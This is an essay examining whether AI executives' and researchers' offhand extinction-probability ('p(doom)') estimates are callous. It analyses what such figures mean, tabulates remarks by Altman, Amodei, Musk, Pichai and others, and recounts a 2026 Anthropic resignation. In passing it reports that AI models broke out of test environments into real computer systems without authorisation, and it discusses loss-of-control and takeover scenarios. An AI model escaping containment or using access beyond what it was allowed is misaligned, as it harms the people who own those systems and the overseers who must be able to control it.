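# Callousness and AI Leaders' Casual Statements of Extinction Probabilities

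## What does it mean to put a probability on human extinction from AI?

Some people who build advanced AI will, if asked, put a percentage on the chance that it kills everyone or ends in a comparable disaster. The nickname for this figure is p(doom), for "probability of doom". Several people who run or work at frontier companies (those building the most capable AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have given figures between 10% and 25%, and they have kept building. Critics think it is callous to give such figures calmly and sometimes jokingly. Whether that criticism is fair depends a good deal on what the percentage means, which is harder to determine than it seems.

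### A degree of belief

A probability of extinction from AI is a credence, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a thing is so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences can't be negative, and across a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities they have to add up to 1. So a person who gives 10% to extinction from AI by some date has to spread the other 90% over the futures in which that doesn't happen. These rules still allow two people to study the same evidence and arrive at 2% and 40%.

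The risk figures most people know come from counting past events. Engineers get an airliner's accident rate by counting flights and crashes, but there are no known past civilisations that built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to count. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while hardly anyone outside would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

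That explains some of the shock, but it's a weaker defence of the number than it may seem. A credence that rests mostly on ignorance is soft, meaning its holder should expect to revise it a lot as evidence comes in, but that doesn't make it any smaller. Someone who says 10% because they have little idea whether AI will kill everyone still thinks that it might.

### What counts as doom, and by when

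Extinction is the death of all humans. Catastrophe is broader and may include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control that most people survive. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" for anything that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, with or without extinction, and p(doom) is usually a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes doom as "in the eye of the beholder". Some people mean that everyone dies, while others mean that civilisation collapses or that humans are no longer in charge.

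The definition of "doom" can change the number several times over. Consider a researcher who gives 5% to extinction, 15% to a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently run the world, and 80% to neither. Her credences are consistent, but her p(doom) is 5% if she thinks the question is only about extinction and 20% if she thinks it covers both outcomes. A colleague might give the full 20% to extinction. If both say "20%" in conversation, they will seem to agree, though he thinks extinction is four times as likely as she does.

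Wording that tries to cover every case doesn't help much. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a post on his blog Digifesto, Sebastian Benthall (2026) picks on one researcher's phrase, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad. He treats the phrase as grimly funny, but the question is serious. Some people would rank permanent subjection to machines close to death and others nowhere near it, so a speaker who doesn't say which outcomes count lets each listener imagine a different disaster.

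The period a probability covers can be just as unclear. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things the term can mean: the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work a person can), the same for superintelligence, and about ten more. One well-known podcaster apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills us. Even when a speaker names a period, others may misreport it. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the risk at more than 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted him correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030.

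There is also the matter of what a speaker takes for granted. Suppose Ann thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it does. Ben thinks it has only a 25% chance of arriving by then, but an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does. Ignoring any other route to extinction, the sums are

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20,

so both of them say 20%, for the same event and the same date, and they disagree about nearly everything. Ann is fairly sure the thing is coming and fairly hopeful about it. Ben doubts that anyone will manage it soon and expects to die if they do. For a person whose job is to build superintelligence, the chance of disaster given success seems to me­rit more attention than the overall product, because success is what that person is working towards. Headlines almost always carry the product.

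A reader who replied to King added that p(doom) isn't conditional on what people do about the risk, so it looks like a constant of physics when it should change with human decisions. This matters more when the speaker heads a frontier company, because someone who says 20% from that position is partly forecasting his own behaviour, while a bystander is forecasting what other people will do.

The usual remedy for vague predictions, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock worked out for political and economic experts, is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline, and wait. Harford (2026) recounts this method in *The problem with P(doom)* and notes drily that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. But anyone who states a p(doom) can still specify, in about one more sentence, which event they mean, by what year, and on what assumptions.

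### From forum slang to general news

The expression "p(doom)" is much older than ChatGPT. In May 2009 a commenter used it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in the dangers of AI, when he asked why people had overestimated it so consistently. He meant the end of the world from any cause. He was sceptical and suspected that frightening people was simply good marketing, an accusation that critics of the AI companies repeated seventeen years later. For more than a decade after his comment, forum regulars and AI researchers used the term as shorthand and casually asked each other for their number.

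By early 2024 King complained that the term had become a shibboleth, and that people used a high figure to show which group they belonged to or to start a conversation. Harford observes that the most common use of predictions of any kind is small talk, and calls it "cognitive snack food". Some of the lightness that offends outsiders seems to come from the word "doom", which is a faintly comic name for the death of everyone. The term began among people who expected their listeners to have thought about the subject already.

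Journalists began using the term in 2023. In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for months. The same article in *The Conversation* explained doom as a "large-scale catastrophe", which includes far more than extinction.

Much of the attention that year came from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did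 not sign. According to the Center's web page, *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was meant to make these worries easier to voice and to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures share them.

The declaration gives no percentage or date, so a person with a credence of 1% could sign it as honestly as a person with a credence of 50%. It also calls for reducing the risk but leaves open whether anyone should stop building AI. It therefore can't show that its signatories held a high p(doom) or that they broke a promise by continuing to build. It does show that in May 2023 the heads of three frontier companies endorsed the view that extinction from AI is a risk on the scale of nuclear war, so none of them can claim not to have considered the possibility.

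The wider public learned the term "p(doom)" in the second week of September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and a senior colleague backed him with a probability estimate. Axios described an online panic as millions of people found out that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Shendruk, who thinks the numbers have no data behind them, defined p(doom) for her readers as the probability that AI causes human extinction. By October, Harford was calling it "suddenly mainstream". The term therefore reached its largest audience in its narrowest and most frightening sense, although many of the estimates in circulation had answered a broader question. The Axios article sets Hinton's figure for extinction next to Amodei's figure for things going "really, really badly", as if both men had been asked the same question.

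### The size of the number

About 8.2 billion people are alive. A 10% chance that all of them die comes to

0.10 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000,000

expected deaths, or something like ten times the toll of the Second World War on the usual estimates. "Expected" has its technical sense here: multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and add up. Small changes in the probability are large on this scale. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, made the point from the other end. Timothy Gowers is a mathematician who had recently joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute, and he reckoned that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

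The definition of doom goes straight into the sum. Benthall writes risk as a product,

R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of the hazard, E (exposure) is the value of what stands in its way, and V (vulnerability) is how badly the hazard damages what it reaches. In the calculation above H is 0.10, E is 8.2 billion lives, and V is 1, because extinction by definition spares nobody. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten has a V of 0.1 and gives 82 million expected deaths. If the catastrophe is a loss of control in which nobody dies, the sum gives zero, which plainly doesn't mean that nothing bad has happened.

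So 820 million is useful for showing scale, but it describes the danger poorly. The calculation assumes that AI kills either everyone or no one, and 820 million deaths is only the average of those two outcomes. The average is also the same whether a tenth of humanity is certain to die or there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, even though the first would leave survivors to rebuild and the second might leave no one.

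The figure of 820 million also counts only people now alive. Benthall notes that, at its widest, the exposure includes every human life between the disaster and the burning out of the sun. Anyone who gives weight to people who may never exist will think the figure far too low. Ethicists have long disputed how much weight such people should get, but the charge of callousness doesn't depend on the answer, since 820 million is already enormous.

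The calculation also leaves out considerations that favour the people who build AI. It omits the good the technology might do, including deaths it might prevent, which is central to the case for rapid development. It also covers the total risk from AI rather than the share that any one person or company adds. If a frontier company closed and its rivals carried on, the total risk might fall only from 10% to 9.9%. The company's own contribution would then be 8.2 million expected deaths, which is a hundredth of the headline figure but still more than any other industry would be allowed to dismiss.

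### The charge

A person who believes there is a one-in-ten chance that the technology they are helping to build will kill everybody may mention this lightly and then go back to work. The charge of callousness, in its simplest form, is that someone who cared enough about the people who would die could not do that. The charge doesn't require that the speaker wants those deaths, only that the prospect of them matters less to the speaker than it should.

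Axios compared such statements to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Most passengers would be appalled, which shows why the charge of callousness comes so easily. But they might be appalled by the casual tone, by the thought that the speaker feels nothing, or by the fact that Boeing is still building the aircraft. These complaints about tone, feeling and conduct are separate, and a speaker can be guilty of one but not the others.

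Harford was referring to tone when he wondered whether the September post had hit a nerve because of its "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". Tone is the easiest of the three to observe, since anyone can read the post or play the recording. It is also the easiest to fix. A press officer could quickly coach executives to sound grave, but that would not change the expected number of deaths.

A complaint about feeling is more fundamental and much harder to prove, because the speaker's words may not show what he feels. Gowers admits that he put off thinking about the subject because he feared what he would feel obliged to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Many listeners assume that anyone who sincerely gives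 a 10% or 20% chance must feel something similar. When the speaker seems comfortable, they conclude that he doesn't believe his number or doesn't care about it.

Gowers's question is partly about conduct, since he would be ashamed of doing nothing. Axios put the public version bluntly: "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?" Executives can't answer that by changing their tone or by proving that they feel anguish in private. An executive who lies awake over the risk and one who jokes about it may approve the same training run. To judge their conduct, a critic has to look at what they build, how fast they build it, what precautions they take, and what would have happened if they had refused.

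## What have AI leaders said, and in what manner?

The charge of callousness is based on roughly a dozen remarks, which most people have seen only as single sentences in a headline or a post. Such a sentence usually doesn't show whether the speaker was answering a question, which outcome he had in mind, or what he said next, and those details are most of the evidence about his tone.

### Altman on "great companies" and "lights out"

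Sam Altman made the most flippant remark by the head of a frontier company, and one of the oldest, in June 2015, when he was co-founding OpenAI. He said that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and added, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." The joke treats the end of the world as a minor drawback of a good business climate. He probably didn't mean it literally, but taken literally it's a gloomier forecast than any percentage the head of a frontier company has given since, because "probably, most likely" means more than 50%. Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* quotes the remark without the surrounding conversation, so readers can't tell whether someone prompted it.

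The same collection includes a blog post from four months earlier, in which Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. Because he had already written about extinction when he joked about it, he can't excuse the joke by saying he hadn't thought about the subject, and the joke doesn't show that he had never taken it seriously.

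His other famous line comes from a question-and-answer session in January 2023. When someone asked for his worst-case scenario for AI, he replied, "Lights out for all of us." He gave no probability, and a person can name a worst case while thinking it very unlikely. Quoted without the question, though, the line sounds like a casual prediction.

Some of the awkward lightness around the subject comes from interviewers. A month later, a CBS interviewer asked Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, a similar question and described feeling "a little bit silly even contemplating it". Nadella answered fairly soberly, saying of runaway AI that "if it happens, it's a real problem".

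Altman then began to sound more optimistic in public. In May 2023, under oath before a Senate committee, he answered another question about worst cases without mentioning extinction, although he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction the same month. By November he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and predicting "the best world ever". Obsolete links the change to OpenAI's approach to profitability and Altman's growing power. He may also have changed his mind. If so, he seems to have changed it again, because *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that he and other OpenAI leaders had just described AI as entering a scary and uncontrollable phase.

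### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given the best-known percentage, because interviewers kept asking for one. On a podcast in October 2023 he put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhere between 10 to 25%". He said this included the risks that an AI model itself goes wrong, that people or states misuse models, that AI sets them against each other, and that society fails to cope. His answer was long and sober. He set no deadline and did not mention extinction.

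A year later, in November 2024, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) "these days". Amodei began to object, and the interviewer teased him that he had learned his lesson. "I never liked those words," Amodei said. "I think they're kinda weird." He said he wanted to measure risks as they came up while disrupting the economic gains as little as possible, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". The joking came from the interviewer. Amodei's answer might trouble a critic more, because he talked mostly about growth after recently giving odds of up to one in four.

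The 25% that people now quote dates from September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage at a conference in Washington. Amodei was appearing with his co-founder Jack Clark. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he began with "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

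These two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a mediocre future. Few people would rule that out after a minute's thought, so the figures look more like a quick answer given on stage than considered probabilities. It's also unclear whether Amodei had become more pessimistic since 2023 or had just picked the top of his old range. Axios reported his earlier estimate as 25%, omitting the lower end of that range.

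The meaning of Amodei's figure has also changed as other people repeated it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the summer of 2025, cited his 10–25% and then said that AI's makers saw a chance of one in ten, or maybe one in five, that it "wipes away our species". A year later Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quoted the 25% and explained in brackets that "the future" meant "our existence". Amodei did not give a figure for extinction in any of these three interviews. Some of the public anger at him is therefore for calmly putting the odds of everyone's death at one in four, when he was describing a broader class of disasters and had complained about the question.

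Dario Amodei's tone changed again in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) took its headline from his statement that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He also told the programme, "We need to slow down," which is almost word for word the opposite of what he had said in November 2024.

### Musk, Pichai and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20%. In July 2025, after his company xAI released its model Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't. In that case, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

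Restoring the first half makes the remark less bleak but does little to soften the second half. Musk talks about a possible disaster as something he would like to watch, and he doesn't mention anyone else who would be caught up in it. People sometimes talk this way about a death they can't prevent, but Musk had just released one of the AI products in question.

Musk hadn't always sounded resigned. *Obsolete* reproduces a scene from *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's book on the history of AI, in which Mark Zuckerberg and several Facebook colleagues invited Musk to dinner and tried to talk him out of his fears. Musk argued that AI might become dangerous before anyone noticed. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them. According to Metz, the others couldn't tell whether he believed it or was posturing.

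Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, discussed the subject on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025. In Axios's version of his answer, which omits some words in the middle, he called himself "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" and then described the underlying risk as "actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. He was separating the danger if nobody responds from the danger that remains after people do, and someone can consistently think the first is high and the second low, even if the optimism sounds breezy beside his admission that the risk is serious. People might not rally in time, though, and the belief that they would is convenient for the head of Google. The only percentage in the conversation was Fridman's, about 10%.

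Editing can also make a remark sound milder than it was. In April 2023 Pichai told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". A voice-over then said he meant control over disinformation and fake images, although his own sentence was not limited to those.

Google DeepMind's leaders have mostly avoided giving a number. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In August 2026, a *Fortune* reporter asked her how likely she thought extinction was. "It's not zero," she said. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." Royle also reports that she thinks it would be irresponsible for the company not to talk about existential risk. Her answer commits her to very little, since even a one-in-a-billion chance isn't zero. But she said openly that any figure would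 be a guess, and nothing in her answer is light-hearted.

In 2011, an interviewer asked Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, about the probability that badly made AI would cause human extinction or human suffering. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies a book arguing against building superintelligence, gives his answer for the year after human-level AI arrives: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He added that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of us, "it would do so pretty efficiently". Legg was explaining why he thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, but the phrase is chilling out of context.

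Less senior researchers sometimes answer more loosely. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100, and apologised that this wasn't pleasant to think about. "Off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something," Krakovna replied. Her answer is harder to fault as offhand because she was estimating the chance of her own death.

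Some of the most casual remarks about AI come from executives who don't think the danger is real. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told a *New Yorker* reporter in 2023 that the software was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never once worried about it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. They may be badly wrong, and careless about checking, but the charge of callousness applies only to people who speak casually about a catastrophe they consider a serious possibility.

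Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, would be a much clearer case of callousness if the reports about him are right. Obsolete cites several independent sources for the claim that Page thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't seem to care. In private, he reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense" and regarded superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. That would be indifference to extinction, which is much worse than a bad joke. But these are other people's accounts of private conversations, and they include only fragments of his wording.

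### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, "is acting responsibly", and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By "self-improving" he meant AI that could make itself more capable without people.

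Coxon followed with six more posts. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that goes through the thread, quotes his explanation that people at Anthropic carry on because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon thought a private company shouldn't take such a step on its own, and that a remedy might require something as costly as a temporary ban on improving AI models.

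He gave no percentage in the posts that the press quoted. He also seems to dislike the usual vocabulary. The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "The word doom is kind of silly," and pointed out that serious people in the industry talk about human extinction. The thread was angry and deliberate. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before he posted, so he had evidently prepared the announcement with some care.

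He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard "the same people express fear privately". If he's right, some of the people whose calm offends listeners are hiding their fear. A critic could then complain that they misled the public about how worried they were, which is a different complaint from callousness.

The weight of this claim depends partly on how long Coxon was there to listen, and the accounts conflict. He wrote that he had spent "the last three years" doing research at both companies. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says he worked for three years at "the lab", meaning Anthropic, but the Associated Press report beneath it correctly divides the time between both companies. paddo repeats a report that Coxon joined Anthropic in July 2026 and a claim by Coxon's critics that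 he lasted only six weeks.

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months. He also said that employees there receive their first shares after six months and that he had left two months too early to get any. Both statements conflict with a July start, which would give him ten weeks at most. Four months is the best-supported figure, and it leaves a little over two and a half years at OpenAI, where he still held shares. So he had a fairly short time to observe Anthropic's leaders. He named none of the people whose private fears he described. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

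### Hubinger, Marks and the other replies

Coxon's resignation became a much bigger story because of a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of finding ways to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. According to the timestamps, he answered Coxon's claim about the end of the decade 83 minutes after it appeared. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was doing what it could, but wrote that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

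The exclamation mark that readers found cheerful comes straight after the words "kill all humans", where it is especially jarring. Hubinger was replying to a post by Coxon that denied the fears were a marketing stunt, and he repeated its word "earnestly". Read below that post, the sentence sounds like insistence that the fears are sincere. This is hard to see in a screenshot of the reply alone. When Axios quoted the sentence two days into the uproar, it replaced the exclamation mark with a full stop, which makes the sentence sound graver.

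Hubinger's estimate was unusually specific. He gave a minimum probability that all humans would die within a stated period. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he spoke on the record and unprompted. But his figure didn't strictly support Coxon's deadline, because Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. VandeHei and Allen nevertheless opened their report by saying that the researchers had warned of destruction "this decade".

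Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years, although some people wondered why insiders had kept quiet until then. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) notes these earlier posts and quotes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that an AI placed in a situation where it thought it could kill us "just murders us". (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Hubinger seems to normally talk about the subject this bluntly, but his earlier audiences were smaller and used to hearing it.

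Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote more formally. He said AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and he thought this could happen in the next few years. VandeHei and Allen describe him as the lead for scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, while Fortune (2026) describes him as leading a team called Cognitive Oversight. In either role, he was in a position to know what colleagues thought, and he said, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

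This fits Coxon's account of private fear, but Marks didn't report a survey, and "concerned" could mean a higher probability, more distress or both. If the most senior people worry most, they are less likely to be indifferent, which counts against the charge of callousness. But they also have the most power to stop, and their worry hasn't led them to do so.

Other staff joined in over the next day or so, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts, which were openly alarmed. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the view common among her peers and wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. "Please look up!" she added. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he found the pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1%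 better chance that people get through this alive. "We are actually just fucking scared," he wrote.

More senior figures were milder. Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution". Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, Anthropic's official statement was about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Given Hubinger's admission that there was no plan yet, this is a fair example of the sensible-sounding phrasing Coxon had complained about.

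### The public reaction

Coxon's first post reached more than 100 million views overnight, 159 million by 10 September and 169 million by the 13th, when it also had 790,000 likes. Hubinger's reply had about 41 million views. X counts how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people read it, but earlier resignations still got far fewer views. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024, with a complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products", got about 6 million. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million.

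paddo puts the difference down to the replies, because one man's accusation had turned into something that his senior colleagues confirmed. That's plausible, but Hubinger answered so quickly that the view counts can't separate his effect from Coxon's. The summer's news had also prepared the audience. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation, and Newton thinks such incidents had made the public readier to believe the warnings. Sharma had resigned before any of that happened.

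Many people did not read the posts as warnings. Axios reported two popular readings of Hubinger's reply, either that he had made a terrible communications blunder or that Anthropic was using fear to advertise itself shortly before selling shares to the public. Neither is quite a charge of callousness. Zeteo came closer when it reprinted the employees' posts with sarcastic comments. Under Hubinger's, it asked whether finding the missing plan wasn't his job, and suggested that perhaps he had spent his working hours on something more important. It also asked Wang whether she bore any personal responsibility "for this mess". These jibes are mostly about the employees' work, not their tone, so Zeteo could have made the same one about a graver post from Hubinger.

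### Christiano's warning

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He had earlier led alignment research at the company and pioneered training AI models on human feedback. That week, according to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it", and that "if that happens then most people could die".

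That warning contains no probability or date. In 2023, before he joined the board, he had estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period, a broader outcome that most people might survive.

Christiano states conditions, distinguishes outcomes and doesn't joke, so his manner gives critics almost nothing to object to. They would have to object instead to his work, which is helping to oversee a company that is building the technology he warns about.

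### How many of the remarks were casual?

The table lists the main remarks by leaders and senior staff who treat the danger as real. It also indicates where the published accounts include no question to the speaker.

| Speaker | Date and setting | What the remark was about | Asked? | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011, interview | Extinction soon after human-level AI, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Yes | Dry |
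| Altman | June 2015 | End of the world, "probably, most likely" | No question published | Joking |
| Altman | January 2023, question-and-answer session | Worst case, no probability | Yes | Blunt |
| Amodei | October 2023, podcast | Catastrophe for civilisation, 10–25% | Yes | Sober |
| Pichai | June 2025, podcast | Underlying risk "pretty high", no figure | No question published | Upbeat |
| Musk | July 2025, after Grok 4's release | Whether AI turns out well, no figure | No question published | Resigned |
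| Amodei | September 2025, on stage | Things going "really, really badly", 25% | Yes | Irritated, then brisk |
| Ibrahim | August 2026, interview | Extinction, "not zero" | Yes | Sober |
| Hubinger | September 2026, post on X | Extinction within a decade, over 10% | No | Emphatic |
| Marks | September 2026, post on X | Extinction or similar within a few years, no figure | No | Sober |
| Christiano | September 2026, written statement | Permanent loss of control over superintelligence, no figure | No question published | Sober |

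Of the eleven remarks, Altman's joke and Musk's wish to be alive to see it are casual in any setting. Five others sound casual or cold mainly when quoted alone: Legg's "efficiently", Altman's "lights out", Pichai's optimism, Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's exclamation mark. Amodei's is the hardest to place, because "really, really badly" is a breezy way to describe a catastrophe, even though he had just objected to the question. The other four are sober in or out of context. Four of the eleven remarks contain a percentage, and only Hubinger gave his without being asked.

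This count probably overstates how often leaders are flippant in public, since journalists and compilers pick striking lines over dull, careful answers. It also can't show how they talk in private. *If Anyone Builds It* accuses people in Silicon Valley of "ghoulishly" trading p(doom) figures "like baseball cards" at parties, whereas Coxon heard fear in private from people who sounded composed in the press. Both accounts could be true, even of the same person.

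## Do the numbers express what the speakers believe?

The charge of callousness needs some evidence that the speakers mean what they say. If Amodei privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, his brisk 25% would be a lie, and a critic would have to accuse him of dishonesty instead. A figure like 25% could be a sincere estimate, a gut feeling put as a number, a way of signalling that the risk is serious without committing to its size, or marketing. More than one of these can be true of the same speaker, but each would lead him to behave somewhat differently, and some of that behaviour is public.

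### The hype charge

The most cynical explanation is that executives talk about extinction because it helps their business. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which should attract investors and staff, and talk of a future catastrophe may distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If this is right, we would expect the people who profit most from excitement about AI to talk about extinction the most, especially when they need money. We would also expect them not to have worried about it before they had something to sell.

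Most of the people with the largest fortunes at stake play the risk down. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, reviewed what current Big Tech leaders had said up to late 2024 and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Tim Cook of Apple, when asked about extinction, called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Huang has perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, and in September 2026 he was still complaining that predictions of doom "are hurtful" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

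Lovely's finding is strong evidence against the theory that Big Tech as a whole promotes the extinction story for profit, but weaker evidence against the same accusation aimed at OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon and Apple had huge businesses to protect, whereas a young company with no profits had to convince investors that it was building something momentous.

The timing of the warnings is harder to interpret. Altman became more cheerful in public as OpenAI grew, and a cynic could say that he used fear only while it helped him raise money. Amodei also sounded more optimistic as Anthropic grew, and in October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to shed his reputation as a pessimist. But if fear brings in money, it is odd that both men toned it down when their companies were raising far more than before. The alarm of September 2026 looks convenient because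 it came shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. Yet Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is a strange thing to tell prospective shareholders.

There is better evidence about when these worries began. In a blog post from February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman described how a machine might destroy humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his explanation that it "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded", and links to a technical paper from that year. Legg gave his answer about extinction in 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, so it isn't evidence that his worry came first.

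David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that concerns about AI risk go back decades, so the claim that they are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". In the same testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and he listed the desire "to make tons of money" among their reasons for building it.

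Leaders can use a long-held worry as a sales pitch, so none of this proves that any particular remark in 2026 was sincere. But some of the companies' harshest critics also think the belief is sincere. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence and that their staff are badly mistaken about it. He considered whether OpenAI's coming share sale had pushed it into a reckless experiment. His case would have been easier to make if the companies were lying, but he writes that the more he talked to people connected to them, the more he came to think that sincere futurist conviction drives their irresponsible behaviour.

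Marketing probably affects when executives talk about the danger and how much they stress it, but it is a poor explanation for why they think there is a danger.

### Gut feelings with a percentage sign

Huang has also attacked the numbers themselves, calling Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades "not grounded on science". Hinton might partly agree. Axios quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" and giving a "gut feeling".

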